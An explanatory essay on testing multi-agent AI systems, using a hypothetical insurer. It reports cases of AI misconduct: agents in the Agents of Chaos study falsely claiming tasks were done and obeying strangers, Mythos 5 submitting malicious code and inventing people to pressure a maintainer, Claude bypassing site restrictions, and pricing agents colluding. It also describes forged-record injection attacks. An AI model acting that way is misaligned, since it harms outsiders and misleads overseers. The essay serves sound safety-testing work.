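Companies can save money by having a strong model delegate reading to a cheaper one. Wang and Mannby (2026), in *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent*, tested how this affects security in two commercial products, Claude Code and Codex. They added forged records to a store of files, left the genuine records in place, and asked questions about 180 invented facts. The table shows the number of facts for which a forgery led to a wrong answer.

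| Test | Strong model alone | Cheaper model alone | Strong model with a cheaper helper | Strong model with an equal helper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, one forgery | 1 | 22 | 20 | 0 |
| Claude Code, several forgeries | 1 | 136 | 75 | 0 |
| Codex, one forgery | 0 | 58 | 44 | 1 |

Delegating to an equally strong helper changed almost nothing, and delegating caused no errors when the store contained no forgeries, so delegation by itself was not the problem.

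Wang and Mannby describe the failure as one that appears only when the system is multi-agent. This is true compared with the strong model, but the cheaper model falls for forgeries by itself, so the system seems to have inherited the failure from that model. A vendor would have had a warning if it had tested the cheaper model as well as the strong one, each by itself.

The system did not just repeat the cheaper model's mistakes, since only 5 of its 20 errors in the first row were on facts that the cheaper model had also got wrong alone. The system was also sometimes stronger than its weakest agent, contrary to what the paper's title suggests. With several forgeries, there were 75 errors when the strong model was involved, compared with 136 when it was not.

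One other kind of forgery did fool Codex's strong model, on 172 of the 180 facts when it worked alone and on all 180 when it delegated. The delegating system plainly inherited this failure from the strong model, so a test of the strong model would have caught it.

Much of the harm seems to come from what a summary leaves out. When Claude Code's strong model opened the forged files itself, it noted every time that they lacked proof of origin. The cheaper model's reports included this in only 96 of 180 cases. An insurer with a cheap intake agent could have the same problem. A fraud agent that scored 95% on original receipts may do worse on summaries that omit details such as an odd date at the bottom.

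### Failures that need more than one agent

*From Monoliths to Swarms* (Malla and Siby, 2026) compared single agents with teams of agents, keeping the model, task, tools and browser the same. One attack used web content to make agents pass a task back and forth until the work stalled. This failure requires more than one agent, so the attack had no effect on single agents. It succeeded 80% of the time on average against teams running on three of the four models, but teams running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted it. The other two attacks aimed to steal login data, which a single agent can also give away, and their success depended mostly on the model.

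A combination of agents can be unsafe even without an attacker. In *Local Work, Global Progress* (2026), agents planned routes for robots that shared a space. A single agent planning for all the robots produced a safe plan in all twenty runs. A team that divided up the robots and had no way to correct the joint plan produced no safe plan in ten runs. In six of those ten, each agent's own robots avoided one another, so each agent's part of the plan passed its check. The conflicts in those six runs must have been between robots assigned to different agents, which no agent's check covered.

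Even the order of the agents can affect a system's decisions. *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology*, the position paper mentioned earlier, reports that with one small Llama model, rearranging the same agents changed the approval rate by up to 59 percentage points. The comparison changes only the relation between the agents, as Yang and colleagues recommend. Larger models may vary less, but an insurer that moved its fraud check ahead of its coverage check would be wise to retest the system.

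### Conventions that no agent chose

Some of the clearest evidence on groups comes from a naming game in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024), played by groups of 24 copies of one model. At each step, two random copies each picked a letter from a list, gaining 100 points if they matched and losing 50 if they didn't. Each copy remembered its last five pairings, and its instructions didn't mention a group. With three of the four models, the whole group was using the same letter by about the fifteenth "population round", each of which covered many pairings.

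The researchers tested for bias by reducing the list to two letters, Q and M. In thousands of trials with no history, none of the models showed a significant preference for either letter. But for every model, groups settled on one letter more often than the other.

The researchers traced how the bias developed in Llama 3.1 70B, which chose M 50.8% of the time in its first pairing, 48.7% in its second and 56.3% in its third. By the third pairing, the model was responding differently to histories that differed only in having the letters swapped. After one pair of mismatches it chose M 85% of the time, but after the same pair with the letters swapped it chose Q only 45% of the time. Differences like this then reinforced themselves, because agents remember a letter that wins more often as a success.

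The shared convention can be defined only for a group, and the bias arises when agents are combined. Neither is a safety failure in itself. Yang and colleagues count a change in behaviour as a security failure only if it breaks a stated protection, and choosing the letter M is harmless. The experiment also doesn't prove that single-agent tests are useless, because a tester could have found the asymmetry by giving one agent a made-up history of two pairings. A test that starts with an empty history would have missed it. Reid and colleagues similarly warn that emergent failures often take time to develop, and recommend running the assembled system through many rounds.

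Barrie and Törnberg objected that the models may recognise the game from their training data and reproduce its known result. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) replied in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* that the models, when asked, assumed they were playing against one partner. If every pair had then kept the first letter that worked, the group would have split among several letters. The reply is more convincing about the bias than about the agreement, since knowing the rules of the game gives no reason to prefer M to Q.

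The researchers could also switch a group from one letter to the other by adding agents that always used the other letter. The share of such agents needed to convert everyone ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and on which letter the group had started with. If hundreds of copies of the insurer's coverage agent shared notes on an awkward clause, a few copies that never changed their reading might be enough to change how all of them read it, or might have no lasting effect. The insurer could not find out which by testing one copy with an empty history.

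### Prices that rise without an agreement

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two agents set prices for competing firms over 300 periods. Each agent saw both firms' past prices and its own sales and profit, and was told to maximise long-run profit. The agents could not communicate and were not told that their rival was an AI.

In a simplified form of the experiment's market, each unit costs 1 to make. If the firms charge *p*₁ and *p*₂, and *x*ᵢ stands for e raised to the power (2 − *p*ᵢ)/0.25, then the first firm sells

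100*x*₁/(*x*₁ + *x*₂ + 1)

units. If each firm sets the best price it can, given the other's, both charge about 1.47. A monopolist that owned both firms would charge about 1.92 and earn roughly half as much again.

Fish and colleagues ran the experiment 21 times with each of two sets of instructions, using GPT-4. One set reminded the agent that a firm usually sells more when it undercuts a rival, and the other stressed profit. Prices were above the competitive level with both sets, and with the one that stressed profit, the firms' combined profits came close to the monopoly level. The researchers found the same pattern with GPT-5.2, a much newer model.

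Collusion is a failure that can be defined only for a group. A lone seller that charges the monopoly price isn't colluding, and economists would say it is pricing well. Fish and colleagues chose GPT-4 because it had done best in a test with only one firm.

To look for a cause, the researchers rewound the runs to an earlier period, replaced one agent's written plan with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and let the runs continue. The agent then set higher prices, so fear of retaliation appears to partly explain the high prices. The companies in Andon Labs' simulations formed their cartels through messages, which a monitor could read. The pricing agents exchanged no messages and made no agreement, so a monitor would have to study their prices.

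### Two weeks in a live deployment

Experiments with fixed rules can miss failures that nobody thought to measure. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave six agents email accounts, a chat server, lasting memory and control of their own virtual machines. Four agents ran on the open-weight model Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. For two weeks, twenty researchers worked with the agents and tried to make them misbehave.

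The study describes eleven cases in which something went wrong. Agents obeyed people who were not their owners, disclosed sensitive information and passed unsafe practices on to other agents. Several reported that they had finished a task when they hadn't. One agent, asked to protect a secret, had no tool for deleting an email, so it disabled its whole email program without checking that the secret was gone. In five other cases the agents resisted, and in one of these they coordinated with each other about a suspicious request.

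Most of these failures look inherited, because an agent that obeys a stranger would probably do so with no other agent around. The spread of unsafe practices is at least amplified. But these labels are guesses, since the study had no matched runs with single agents. Shapira and colleagues call their work exploratory, and it shows that such failures can happen but not how often. People also prompted most of the agents' actions, so the two-week study provides little evidence about agents that run by themselves.

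The false reports are the most useful finding for the insurer because they are real cases in which an agent's final message did not match the outcome.

### When other agents make a system safer

Yang and colleagues stress that the same arrangement can raise or lower risk, depending on the model, the roles and what needs protecting. *ACIArena* (2026), a benchmark of attacks that spread between agents, found that systems with a critic, an agent whose job is to challenge the others, were generally more secure. A critic that communicated in only one direction also limited the spread of malicious content, while one in dense discussion with other agents made the system more robust but often failed to stop the spread.

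Critics helped there, but reviewers did little for Srinivasan and colleagues' programming teams. One possible reason is that a reviewer could only ask for changes, while the agent in charge of safety could make them. In the same study's consulting tasks, an independent ethics lead with authority over the team raised Opus 4.1's ethics scores above those of a single agent.

The robot planners also improved once they could correct the joint plan. With corrections, the team reached its target in all twenty runs, while the single agent reached its target in sixteen. That difference could be due to chance, but the team's final plan was at least as good as the single agent's in every run and better in eighteen.

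### Why one 60% is not another

Security studies often report an attack success rate, the share of attacks that work. Thirteen of the 44 works in Yang and colleagues' audit calculated one, and they did not all count the same thing.

Suppose a tester sends 100 claim forms with hidden instructions through the insurer's system. The intake agent copies the instruction into its record 60 times, and the payment agent makes a wrong payment 12 times. A benchmark that counts copied instructions would report a 60% success rate for the attack, while one that counts wrong payments would report 12% for the same system. The success rate also depends on the number of tries. An attack with a 17% chance of working on each try has about a 60% chance of working at least once in five independent tries.

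The results of the studies above are also hard to compare because they measure different things. Malla and Siby's 80% is the share of attacks that trapped a team in a loop. Wang and Mannby's 42% (75 of 180) is the share of facts on which an agent gave the forged answer when it would otherwise have been right. The difference between these figures doesn't mean that the first attack is twice as dangerous. Even single-agent results are hard to compare across benchmarks. Li, Fung and colleagues found that four safety benchmarks ranked the same 12 models in unrelated orders.

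A single rate for the whole system also doesn't show where an attack stopped. If no hostile form leads to a payment, the intake agent may have rejected them all, or the instruction in a form may have fooled three agents before the payment system blocked it. The insurer would be much closer to a loss in the second case.

Yang and colleagues recommend stating what each rate counts, such as messages, agents or whole runs, and reporting ordinary performance separately. The insurer needs to know how many hostile claims end in a wrong payment and how many honest claims the same system still pays, because a system that refuses every claim has an attack success rate of zero.

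## How to test an assembled multi-agent system

The insurer can get both of those numbers only by running its four agents together. Reid and colleagues set out most of a procedure for this in 2025, for organisations that control every agent, and extended it in August 2026. No company appears to have published an account of the whole procedure. Anthropic has published one step, a comparison of a single agent with two kinds of team, and the researchers who tested sepsis programs and forged records made similar comparisons. The insurer's results and costs are again invented, but the sample sizes follow from standard statistics.

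### Fixing the system and the measure

The insurer first records the version of each model, the instructions, tools and permissions of each agent, the order in which the agents work, and the memory they share. It changes none of this until the test ends. Reid and colleagues also suggest rewording the prompts slightly, without changing their meaning, to see whether the system behaves differently. If it does, the test result may not hold after the next small edit.

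The test boundary should include everything the agents can alter or learn from, which here means the claim files, the policy database, the shared notes, the payment system and the staff who check payments. Customers and fraudsters stay outside it, so the tester has to simulate them. The boundary is harder to draw when the set of agents changes. If an orchestrator can create helpers, the insurer can't list them in advance, but it can set the rules for creating them.

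The main measure should describe what happens to the customer. For example, the insurer could count a claim as a failure if it ends in the wrong decision or the wrong amount. It can also track delays, leaks of personal data and the cost per claim, but it should choose the main measure before seeing any results. Whoever scores a claim should compare the payment with the customer's original form. If the scorer relies on the intake agent's record instead, a payment based on a mistake in that record will look correct.

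### Matched comparisons

If the assembled system fails on 10% of claims, the insurer doesn't know whether the interaction between agents caused the failures. It can find out by running versions of the system that each differ from the original in one respect. Yang and colleagues warn that features of a multi-agent system often change together, so a tester who can't change one feature alone should report what else changed.

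When agents work in a chain, cutting the connection between two agents stops the work. For example, a payment agent can't pay a claim it never receives. The tester can instead replace or edit the message that passes between them.

| Version | What the tester changes | What it means if this version fails less often |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | Nothing | (the baseline) |
| One agent | A single agent handles the whole claim, with the same model, tools and total budget | Dividing the work does more harm than good |
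| Checked records | Staff correct each intake record before the coverage agent reads it | Intake errors are reaching later agents |
| Blind fraud check | The fraud agent doesn't see the coverage decision | The fraud agent has been deferring to the coverage agent |
| No fraud check | Approved claims go straight to payment | The fraud agent causes more wrong decisions than it prevents |

Removing the fraud agent also removes a chance to send an incomplete claim back, so that comparison measures the combined effect of two changes. The insurer could separate them by keeping the agent and letting it return claims but not refuse them.

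### How many runs a comparison takes

Suppose the full system fails on 10% of claims and the version with checked records fails on 5%. The insurer wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm if there is none. It then needs this many runs of each version:

*n* = [1.96√(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + 0.842√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the failure rates and *p̄* is their average. For 5% and 10%, *n* is 435, so the comparison takes 870 runs. Telling 5% from 20% takes only 76 runs of each version, but telling 5% from 7% takes about 2,200.

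The formula assumes that each version handles different claims. Putting the same claims through both versions usually takes fewer, because a difficult claim is then difficult for both. If *d* is the share of claims that one version gets right and the other gets wrong, and δ is the difference in failure rates, the insurer needs about

[1.96√*d* + 0.842√(*d* − δ²)]² / δ²

claims. If checking the records rescues 7% of claims and spoils 2%, then *d* is 0.09, δ is 0.05, and 281 claims are enough. If the two versions fail on unrelated claims, the saving disappears and the insurer needs 438. It can get a rough idea of *d* by running the unchanged system twice on the same hundred claims, since *d* will include at least some of that ordinary variation. Until then, 435 is a sensible number to budget for.

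These figures also treat every claim as separate evidence. When agents share a memory, one bad note can spoil fifty claims. For groups of *m* claims that share a memory, with a correlation of ρ between results in the same group, the number of runs grows by a factor of

1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

If the runs are in groups of 50 with a correlation of 0.05 within each group, the test needs about 1,500 runs instead of 435. Wiping the memory after each claim avoids this increase, but the test then misses any failures that the memory causes.

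The total grows quickly with the number of questions:

| What the insurer compares | Versions | Runs at 435 each |
|---|---|---|
| One change with the full system | 2 | 870 |
| Four changes, each with the full system | 5 | 2,175 |
| Every combination of four on-or-off changes | 16 | 6,960 |
| Ten agents that all talk to one another, with one link cut at a time | 46 | 20,010 |

Repeating everything in simulated storm conditions would double each total. More comparisons also raise the chance of at least one false alarm, which could reach 20% with four. The insurer can bring it back to 5% by allowing each comparison a 1.25% risk, but each version then needs 618 runs.

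Few companies will want to test everything, and they can skip any comparison whose result wouldn't change what they do. If a regulator requires a fraud check, the insurer doesn't need to test the system without one. It should start with the parts where an error would do the most harm or spread furthest, which in a chain of agents usually means the first handoff. Reid and colleagues cite a study of a planner, an executor and a critic in which a flawed plan at the first step was the best single predictor of failure, and later agents corrected few of the errors that reached them.

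The insurer could also screen all five versions for large effects with 76 runs each, 380 in total. A screen that size would miss a rise from 5% to 10% about four times in five, so the insurer could use it to choose which links to examine first, but not to rule any link out.

### Planting faults at the handoffs

Some faults are too rare to turn up in an ordinary test. By the rule of three, a test of 435 claims with no double payments is still consistent with a double-payment rate of one in 145. The tester therefore causes such faults deliberately. Reid and colleagues suggest making agents unavailable, corrupting or delaying their messages, and having tools return contradictory results. The tester then checks whether the system keeps the fault from spreading, amplifies it or recovers from it.

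| Planted fault | Acceptable result |
|---|---|
| The intake record gives the wrong date for the power cut | The coverage agent finds no power cut on that date and sends the claim back |
| The record doesn't say whether anyone has checked the customer's identity | No payment until someone checks |
| The fraud agent is offline for ten minutes | The claim waits |
| Two searches return different policy limits | A person decides |
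| The approval arrives twice | The customer receives one payment |

The size of the damage also matters. In a hypothetical example from Reid and colleagues, a tester plants one wrong figure in a manufacturer's demand forecast, then adds up the resulting unnecessary spending on materials, overtime and shipping. In a similar test, the insurer could overstate the value of spoiled food by $50 in each of 100 records, a total of $5,000. If the system then overpays by $12,000, the agents have multiplied the error by 2.4.

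Planted faults also help estimate how often real ones do harm. If 30% of the planted date errors end in a wrong decision, and the intake agent gets the date wrong on 5% of claims, about 1.5% of all claims should fail this way. This estimate holds only if the planted errors are as hard to notice as the real ones, so the tester should copy mistakes the intake agent has made before.

### Raising realism in stages

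Reid and colleagues recommend four stages: simplified simulations, an isolated copy of the real environment, a limited pilot, and full deployment with monitoring. The insurer might begin with only the intake and coverage agents and a few simple claims. It would then connect all four agents to copies of its databases and rerun the claims from a past storm. After that, it would let the agents pay small, real claims.

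Each stage's results should roughly match those of the stage before. If the system fails on 3% of claims in the isolated copy and 9% in the pilot, the insurer should find out why before it raises the payment limit. The insurer should also investigate if the pilot goes surprisingly well, because staff supervise a pilot closely and may fix bad handoffs before they cause damage. It should count those corrections as failures if nobody will be there to make them after the pilot.

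Reid and colleagues also suggest multiplying a simulated failure rate by a safety factor, which should be larger when the real setting is more complicated. A simulated rate of 2% and a factor of three would give a planning figure of 6%. Choosing the factor is a matter of judgement, at least the first time. If the pilot then shows a rate of 5%, a factor of 2.5 would have been about right, and the insurer can use that as a starting point for the next version.

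### Realism without harm to outsiders

A realistic test can hurt people who have nothing to do with it. In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) ran cybersecurity tests on seven models, with 122 runs in all. It gave the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse to find the limits of what the models could do. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations across ten of the runs. Most came from Anthropic's Mythos 5. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the intended scope in nine of its 43 runs. In the worst case, an agent submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and invented several people to press the maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused.

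UK AISI found that no harm resulted, but it acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it. The task was hard, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it couldn't succeed within the rules. Nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone. The unsanctioned activity began on 25 July. The institute had no system for watching the test itself, so it noticed the activity through its general security monitoring, on 28 July.

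One agent also left public messages explaining how to reuse its accounts and files, and later agents found and used them. The institute had set up the runs separately, but they accidentally became a multi-agent system, so their results were no longer independent.

Other tests reached the outside world by mistake. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which testers told Claude it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. Anthropic's first search of its records covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed one of the four. A later search of about 481 million found no others as serious.

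In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) added milder examples. Claude had submitted a sensitive form on a real website and worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee. Some cases involved US government websites. Anthropic judged the impact minimal but has since cut live web access for its internal evaluations, according to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026).

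UK AISI paused its riskiest cybersecurity tests. By 1 October it had restricted internet access, introduced live monitoring and changed how it designs tests, and was able to resume most of its work, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Later that month, its *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) argued that a test environment must prevent harm however the models behave. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier the company now runs, which blocks an attempt to escape a test before the action happens, ends the task and alerts a person.

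An insurer's agents are less likely to attack anyone, but they could still cause trouble. During a replay of old claims, the intake agent might email hundreds of customers asking for photographs of food they threw away last year. The fraud agent might report a real person to an industry register. The insurer should give the agents dummy versions of email, payments and outside registers, and block every other connection with software that the agents can't change. Someone should also watch the test and be able to stop it.

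A drawback of isolation is that capable models may notice it. When UK AISI later studied the July incident in simulation, it left GPT-6 Astra out of part of the analysis because the model recognised the simulation too often. The insurer can make its dummy systems more convincing by having them return replies recorded from the real ones. It has little reason to use live connections before the pilot, since most of the realism it needs comes from the claims.

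### Testing the reviewers and deciding when to retest

Any staff who check a sample of payments are part of the system, so the insurer should test them too. Reid and colleagues recommend slipping known errors into the queue and counting how many the staff catch, first with plenty of time and then under a normal workload.

Suppose staff catch 36 of 40 planted errors in a quiet week and 22 of 40 in a storm week. They know how to recognise the errors, so more training would probably help less than a limit on how many claims each person reviews. With only 40 errors, the true storm-week catch rate could be from about 40% to 69%. The planted errors should be rare, because a reviewer who finds one every few minutes will look harder than usual. The insurer must remove each planted claim before it is paid.

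Reviewers must also be able to work out what went wrong. The insurer can test this by giving them finished claims and asking which agent made the decisive mistake, on what evidence, and when someone could have stopped it. If each review takes two hours, reviewers won't have time to do it during a storm.

As with a single agent, a new model, tool or set of instructions calls for a new test, and so does new policy wording. Before launch, the insurer should add triggers for the system as a whole, such as:

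- a new agent or link, or a different order of work;
- a kind of claim that the test didn't include;
- a sharp rise in the share of decisions that staff overrule;
- a fall in the share of planted errors that staff catch.

The insurer doesn't need to repeat all 2,175 runs after every trigger. After a change to the coverage agent, for example, it could rerun the full system and the comparisons on either side of that agent, and leave the rest for the next major release.

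### How a system-level test can mislead

A model judge may make the same mistakes as the agents and therefore mark them as correct. Reid and colleagues call this evaluator false consensus. They cite a study of more than 350 language models, which found that when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time.

A judge can agree with human markers on most claims and still miss many failures. Suppose the agents are right on 90% of claims, and the judge passes all of those but catches only half of the failures. The judge then agrees with the human markers on 95% of claims. If two versions of the system had true failure rates of 5% and 10%, their measured rates would be 2.5% and 5%. The insurer would need about 906 runs of each version to tell them apart, compared with 435 if the judge caught every failure.

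The warning sign is that the judge agrees with staff much less often on claims the agents got wrong. To look for it, the insurer needs a sample with plenty of known failures. Reid and colleagues advise repeating the check whenever the tasks, the base models or the links between agents change. Code can replace the judge for payment amounts. For decisions that code can't check, the judge should work from the original documents, as NIST's probes do. According to NIST's *Building Evaluation Probes into Agentic AI*, the probes also check whether the agent left out part of the source's message and whether the evidence is strong enough. They record a reason for each verdict, which a person can check against the policy.

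Simulated customers cause a different problem when they are too tidy, answering every question and never attaching the wrong photograph. Reid and colleagues caution that structured inputs can hide failures that messy real information would expose. The insurer can compare simulated conversations with real ones from shadow mode. If the agents ask for missing information on 5% of simulated claims and 30% of real ones, the simulation is too easy. The tester can build new simulated customers from real messages, keeping the gaps and contradictions. Yang and Shi's customer-service experiment showed that changing the simulated customer can change the result.

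Short runs miss failures that build up slowly. Reid and colleagues describe a case from AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a chat and files. In mid-2025, OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts for an event. When o3 asked Claude Sonnet to look up the list, Sonnet created an empty file with a suitable name, and other agents then treated the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents spent four days searching for the list while people repeatedly told them it wasn't real. A one-hour test might have recorded only an empty file.

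A failure rate that rises with the length of the run or the age of the shared memory is a sign of this drift. The insurer should add a few month-long simulations to its many short runs, and start some of the short runs with a memory full of old notes. It could also plant a false note on the first day of a month-long simulation and check whether any agent still treats it as true on the thirtieth.

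Finally, a reader can infer the wrong cause from a log. In the July incident, Mythos 5 referred to the people it was attacking as "personas", so a reader might conclude that it attacked because it thought they weren't real. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues tested that explanation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). They condensed the record of the run into a summary that stopped just before the attack, added evidence that the maintainer was a real person, and let the model continue with simulated tools. With 16 such additions, Mythos 5 still attacked every time. When the researchers asked it directly, it usually said that an attack would harm a real person, so a belief that the people weren't real can't be the whole explanation. An explicit instruction not to attack worked far better than the extra evidence, but the model still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

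The insurer should be suspicious of any explanation that rests only on the order of events or on an agent's own account. If a false claim got through after the intake agent wrote "identity confirmed", the tester can rerun the claim from that point, fifty times with those two words deleted and fifty times with them left in. A large difference in how often the false claim gets through would show that the words mattered. If no single edit makes a difference, the failure may come from several reasonable steps that are harmful only together, and the tester will have to change them in combination.

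### Whether the test is worth its cost

A company could object that this testing costs too much and still won't resemble real use, and Reid and colleagues concede much of this. They acknowledge that the number of possible states multiplies with each added agent, that every result needs repeated runs, and that simplified simulations differ widely from deployment.

Whether the test costs too much depends mostly on how many claims the insurer settles. Suppose 2,175 runs at $3 each cost about $6,500, and preparing the claims and dummy systems costs another $100,000. If the insurer settles 500 claims a day, a failure rate of 10% instead of 5% means 25 more errors a day. Even if all of them are the cheaper of its two kinds of error, at $300 each, they cost $7,500 a day. A test that led the insurer to fix the problem would pay for itself in about two weeks. With 20 claims a day, it would take almost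 a year. An insurer that small would probably do better to have a person approve every payment, or to replace the agents with a fixed workflow, which Reid and colleagues recommend considering in any case.

Differences between the test and deployment distort a comparison of two versions less than they distort a single failure rate, because both versions face the same simplifications. If the simulated claims are too easy, the full system might fail on 4% of them but 10% of real claims, and correcting the intake records should still help. A failure in the test is also better evidence about deployment than a success. A system that pays a claim twice when a message arrives twice in the test will probably do the same in deployment.

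A comparison can still mislead if the simulation leaves out what causes the trouble, such as handwriting that the intake agent misreads. The insurer can guard against this by repeating its most important comparison during the pilot, sending half of the small claims through each version. At 50 small claims a day, 870 claims would take about two and a half weeks.

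## Testing when other organisations control some of the agents

The insurer could run those tests because it controlled all four agents. Suppose it now lets repair firms' agents quote for storm damage and book the work, and lets customers' AI assistants file claims. It can freeze only its own agents before a test, and it may not know which customers are using an assistant.

Reid and colleagues sort deployments into three tiers by the minimum set of rules that binds any two interacting agents. Under singular governance, one organisation runs every agent. Under federated governance, several organisations run their own agents but share an agreement and technical rules, set by the participants or a platform. In open environments, no one governs the whole system, and any common rules are voluntary.

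The insurer's enlarged system includes all three tiers. Its own four agents are under singular governance, the repairers that signed its network agreement are under federated governance, and an unknown assistant that fills in the web form comes from the open environment. A tester has less access to the agents in each successive tier.

| | Singular governance | Federated governance | Open environment |
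|---|---|---|---|
| What the insurer can see | Traces from every agent | Its own traces, the messages exchanged, and whatever the agreement makes others disclose | Its own traces and the messages exchanged |
| What it can change | Any agent, link or tool | Its own agents, and the shared rules if the others agree | Its own agents |
| What it can repeat | Any case, with the same versions | A joint case, if the others keep their versions fixed | Its own side of the exchange |

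An organisation enters a tier by deciding where to deploy its agents, but the other agents there can change without its involvement. The insurer, for example, may have tested its web form with simulated human customers before assistants started using it. Reid and colleagues point out that a separate interface for assistants wouldn't solve this, because an undeclared assistant could still use the one meant for humans.

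### Interface tests and shared sandboxes

A conformance test checks whether another firm's agent follows the agreed rules at the interface. For example, an insurer can send a roofer's agent a fixed set of messages and check that every quote includes a price and a start date, and that the agent books only one job if the same booking arrives twice. The roofer doesn't have to reveal its model or how it sets prices, so the insurer can repeat the test often.

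Agents from different organisations can use the same format but interpret its fields differently. Reid and colleagues give "deadline" and "authorised" as examples. The insurer might use "authorised" to mean that the roofer may inspect the damage, while the roofer's agent treats it as permission to start work. The agreement should define such terms, and the conformance test should check what the agent does after receiving a message that contains them.

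To test longer exchanges, the firms can connect their agents in a shared sandbox, an isolated environment with invented claims. Reid and colleagues recommend agreements that require joint testing and shared results. In one of their hypothetical cases, a purchasing agent negotiates for several days with authority to spend $20,000. Partway through, its owner cuts the limit to $10,000, but the agent checked its authority only at the start and commits to more than the new limit. The insurer could test for this by cutting a repair budget after the roofer's agent has made its first offer. With the other firms' consent, it could also plant faults and make the tests more realistic in stages, as it did with its own agents.

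A roofer may not want competitors to see how its agent bargains, and it could enter a better-behaved version in the sandbox. A hundred fair quotes there therefore don't prove that the agent it deploys will quote fairly when money is at stake.

### Trials with unfamiliar partners

Without a joint test, the insurer can build stand-ins for the repairers' agents. Reid and colleagues suggest simulating a range of plausible counterparts, which could include copies of the insurer's own agent. They consider this weaker evidence because it depends on guesses about how the real agents work. Copies may be especially easy to work with, since they are likely to interpret an ambiguous message the same way. The insurer should also keep some stand-ins out of development, for the same reason it keeps some claims out.

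This method comes from research on reinforcement learning, in which agents learn from rewards. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021) introduced about 85 test scenarios. *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) explains that the agents under test know the environment from training but have never encountered the other agents in it, called the "background population". Because the environment is familiar, researchers can focus on how well the agents cope with unfamiliar agents.

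The 2024 Concordia Contest applied the idea to language models. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes how 25 teams built agents for text-based situations such as haggling over fruit, organising a strike and choosing a pub with friends. Every entry used the same small model, Gemma 2, so the teams competed only on the software around it. They could practise on public scenarios, but the final evaluation used 14 scenarios they had not seen.

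The organisers tested each agent in two kinds of group. In "resident" mode, most of the group were copies of the agent, and they met a few outsiders. In "visitor" mode, the agent joined a group in which others were the majority. The insurer would need both tests, because its agents might receive one new repairer or might join a platform that repairers already dominate.

The average score was 0.426 on a scale from 0 (the worst possible) to 1 (the best). Only five agents did significantly better than the organisers' baseline, a simple "rational agent". Several teams reported much higher scores in development than in the final evaluation, and Smith and colleagues suggest that these teams had fitted their agents to the practice scenarios. The drop can't be attributed to unfamiliar partners alone, because the final scenarios also changed the time, the place and the number of players. Gemma 2 is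 also far weaker than current models.

*Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (2026) separates these changes, with one track for new teammates in familiar layouts and another for new layouts. According to the paper, it is largely unverified whether general-purpose agents that learn from their recent history can adapt to truly unfamiliar, varied teammates.

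*NestRL* (2026) shows that an agent's test results can depend heavily on its partner. An agent built on GPT-6.1 had to prepare recipes with a partner. It succeeded every time with partners that did not adapt to it. With unfamiliar partners that did adapt, it succeeded 89% of the time if every partner could make every recipe, but only 33% of the time if partners had different abilities. When every partner could make every recipe, the agent could choose one and let its partner follow. A vendor that tested a similar agent only with partners that never adapt would have reported a perfect score, though these figures come from one agent design in a game.

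*Distilling LLM Reasoning into an Interpretable Policy Tree for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) describes an efficient way to use a small pool of partners. The researchers developed an agent with one partner and tested it with the others, then repeated this until every partner had been used for development. They also swapped the two players' roles. With six stand-in repairers, the insurer would get 30 combinations of one development partner and one unfamiliar test partner.

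Those 30 pairings still involve only six repairers. Even if the six were a random sample of real firms and none caused a serious failure, the insurer could be 95% confident only that fewer than 39% of firms would cause one, because 0.61⁶ is about 0.05. More claims per repairer wouldn't help much. With 30 different repairers and no failures, that 39% limit would fall to about 10%. Cost is an obstacle, and *LLM Agents for Deliberative Collaboration* (2026) gives it as a reason for not testing extensively how its results depend on the mix of partners.

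### A simulated market

A trial with one repairer at a time can't show what happens when dozens compete. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market that Microsoft built to study that kind of competition. Each customer had an assistant agent and each business had a service agent. The assistants searched for businesses, asked questions, received offers and paid. The larger version had 100 invented customers and 300 invented businesses, which were either restaurants or building contractors.

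The researchers scored each transaction by what the customer gained:

*U* = *VF* − *P*

Each customer's gain is *F* × *V* − *P*, where *V* is the value of having the request met, *P* is the price paid, and *F* is 1 if the purchase meets every requirement and 0 otherwise. *V* is set at twice the average price of the requested items. If those items cost $20 on average, a customer who gets everything for $18 gains $22, while one who pays $18 for an incomplete order loses $18. The score for the whole market is the sum of these gains and losses.

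When the researchers gave each assistant the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible total gain. The assistants did worse when they had to search for themselves, and worse still when the search returned more results. In the larger restaurant market, going from three results to 100 cut the total gain by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning, and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, no matter how many they saw.

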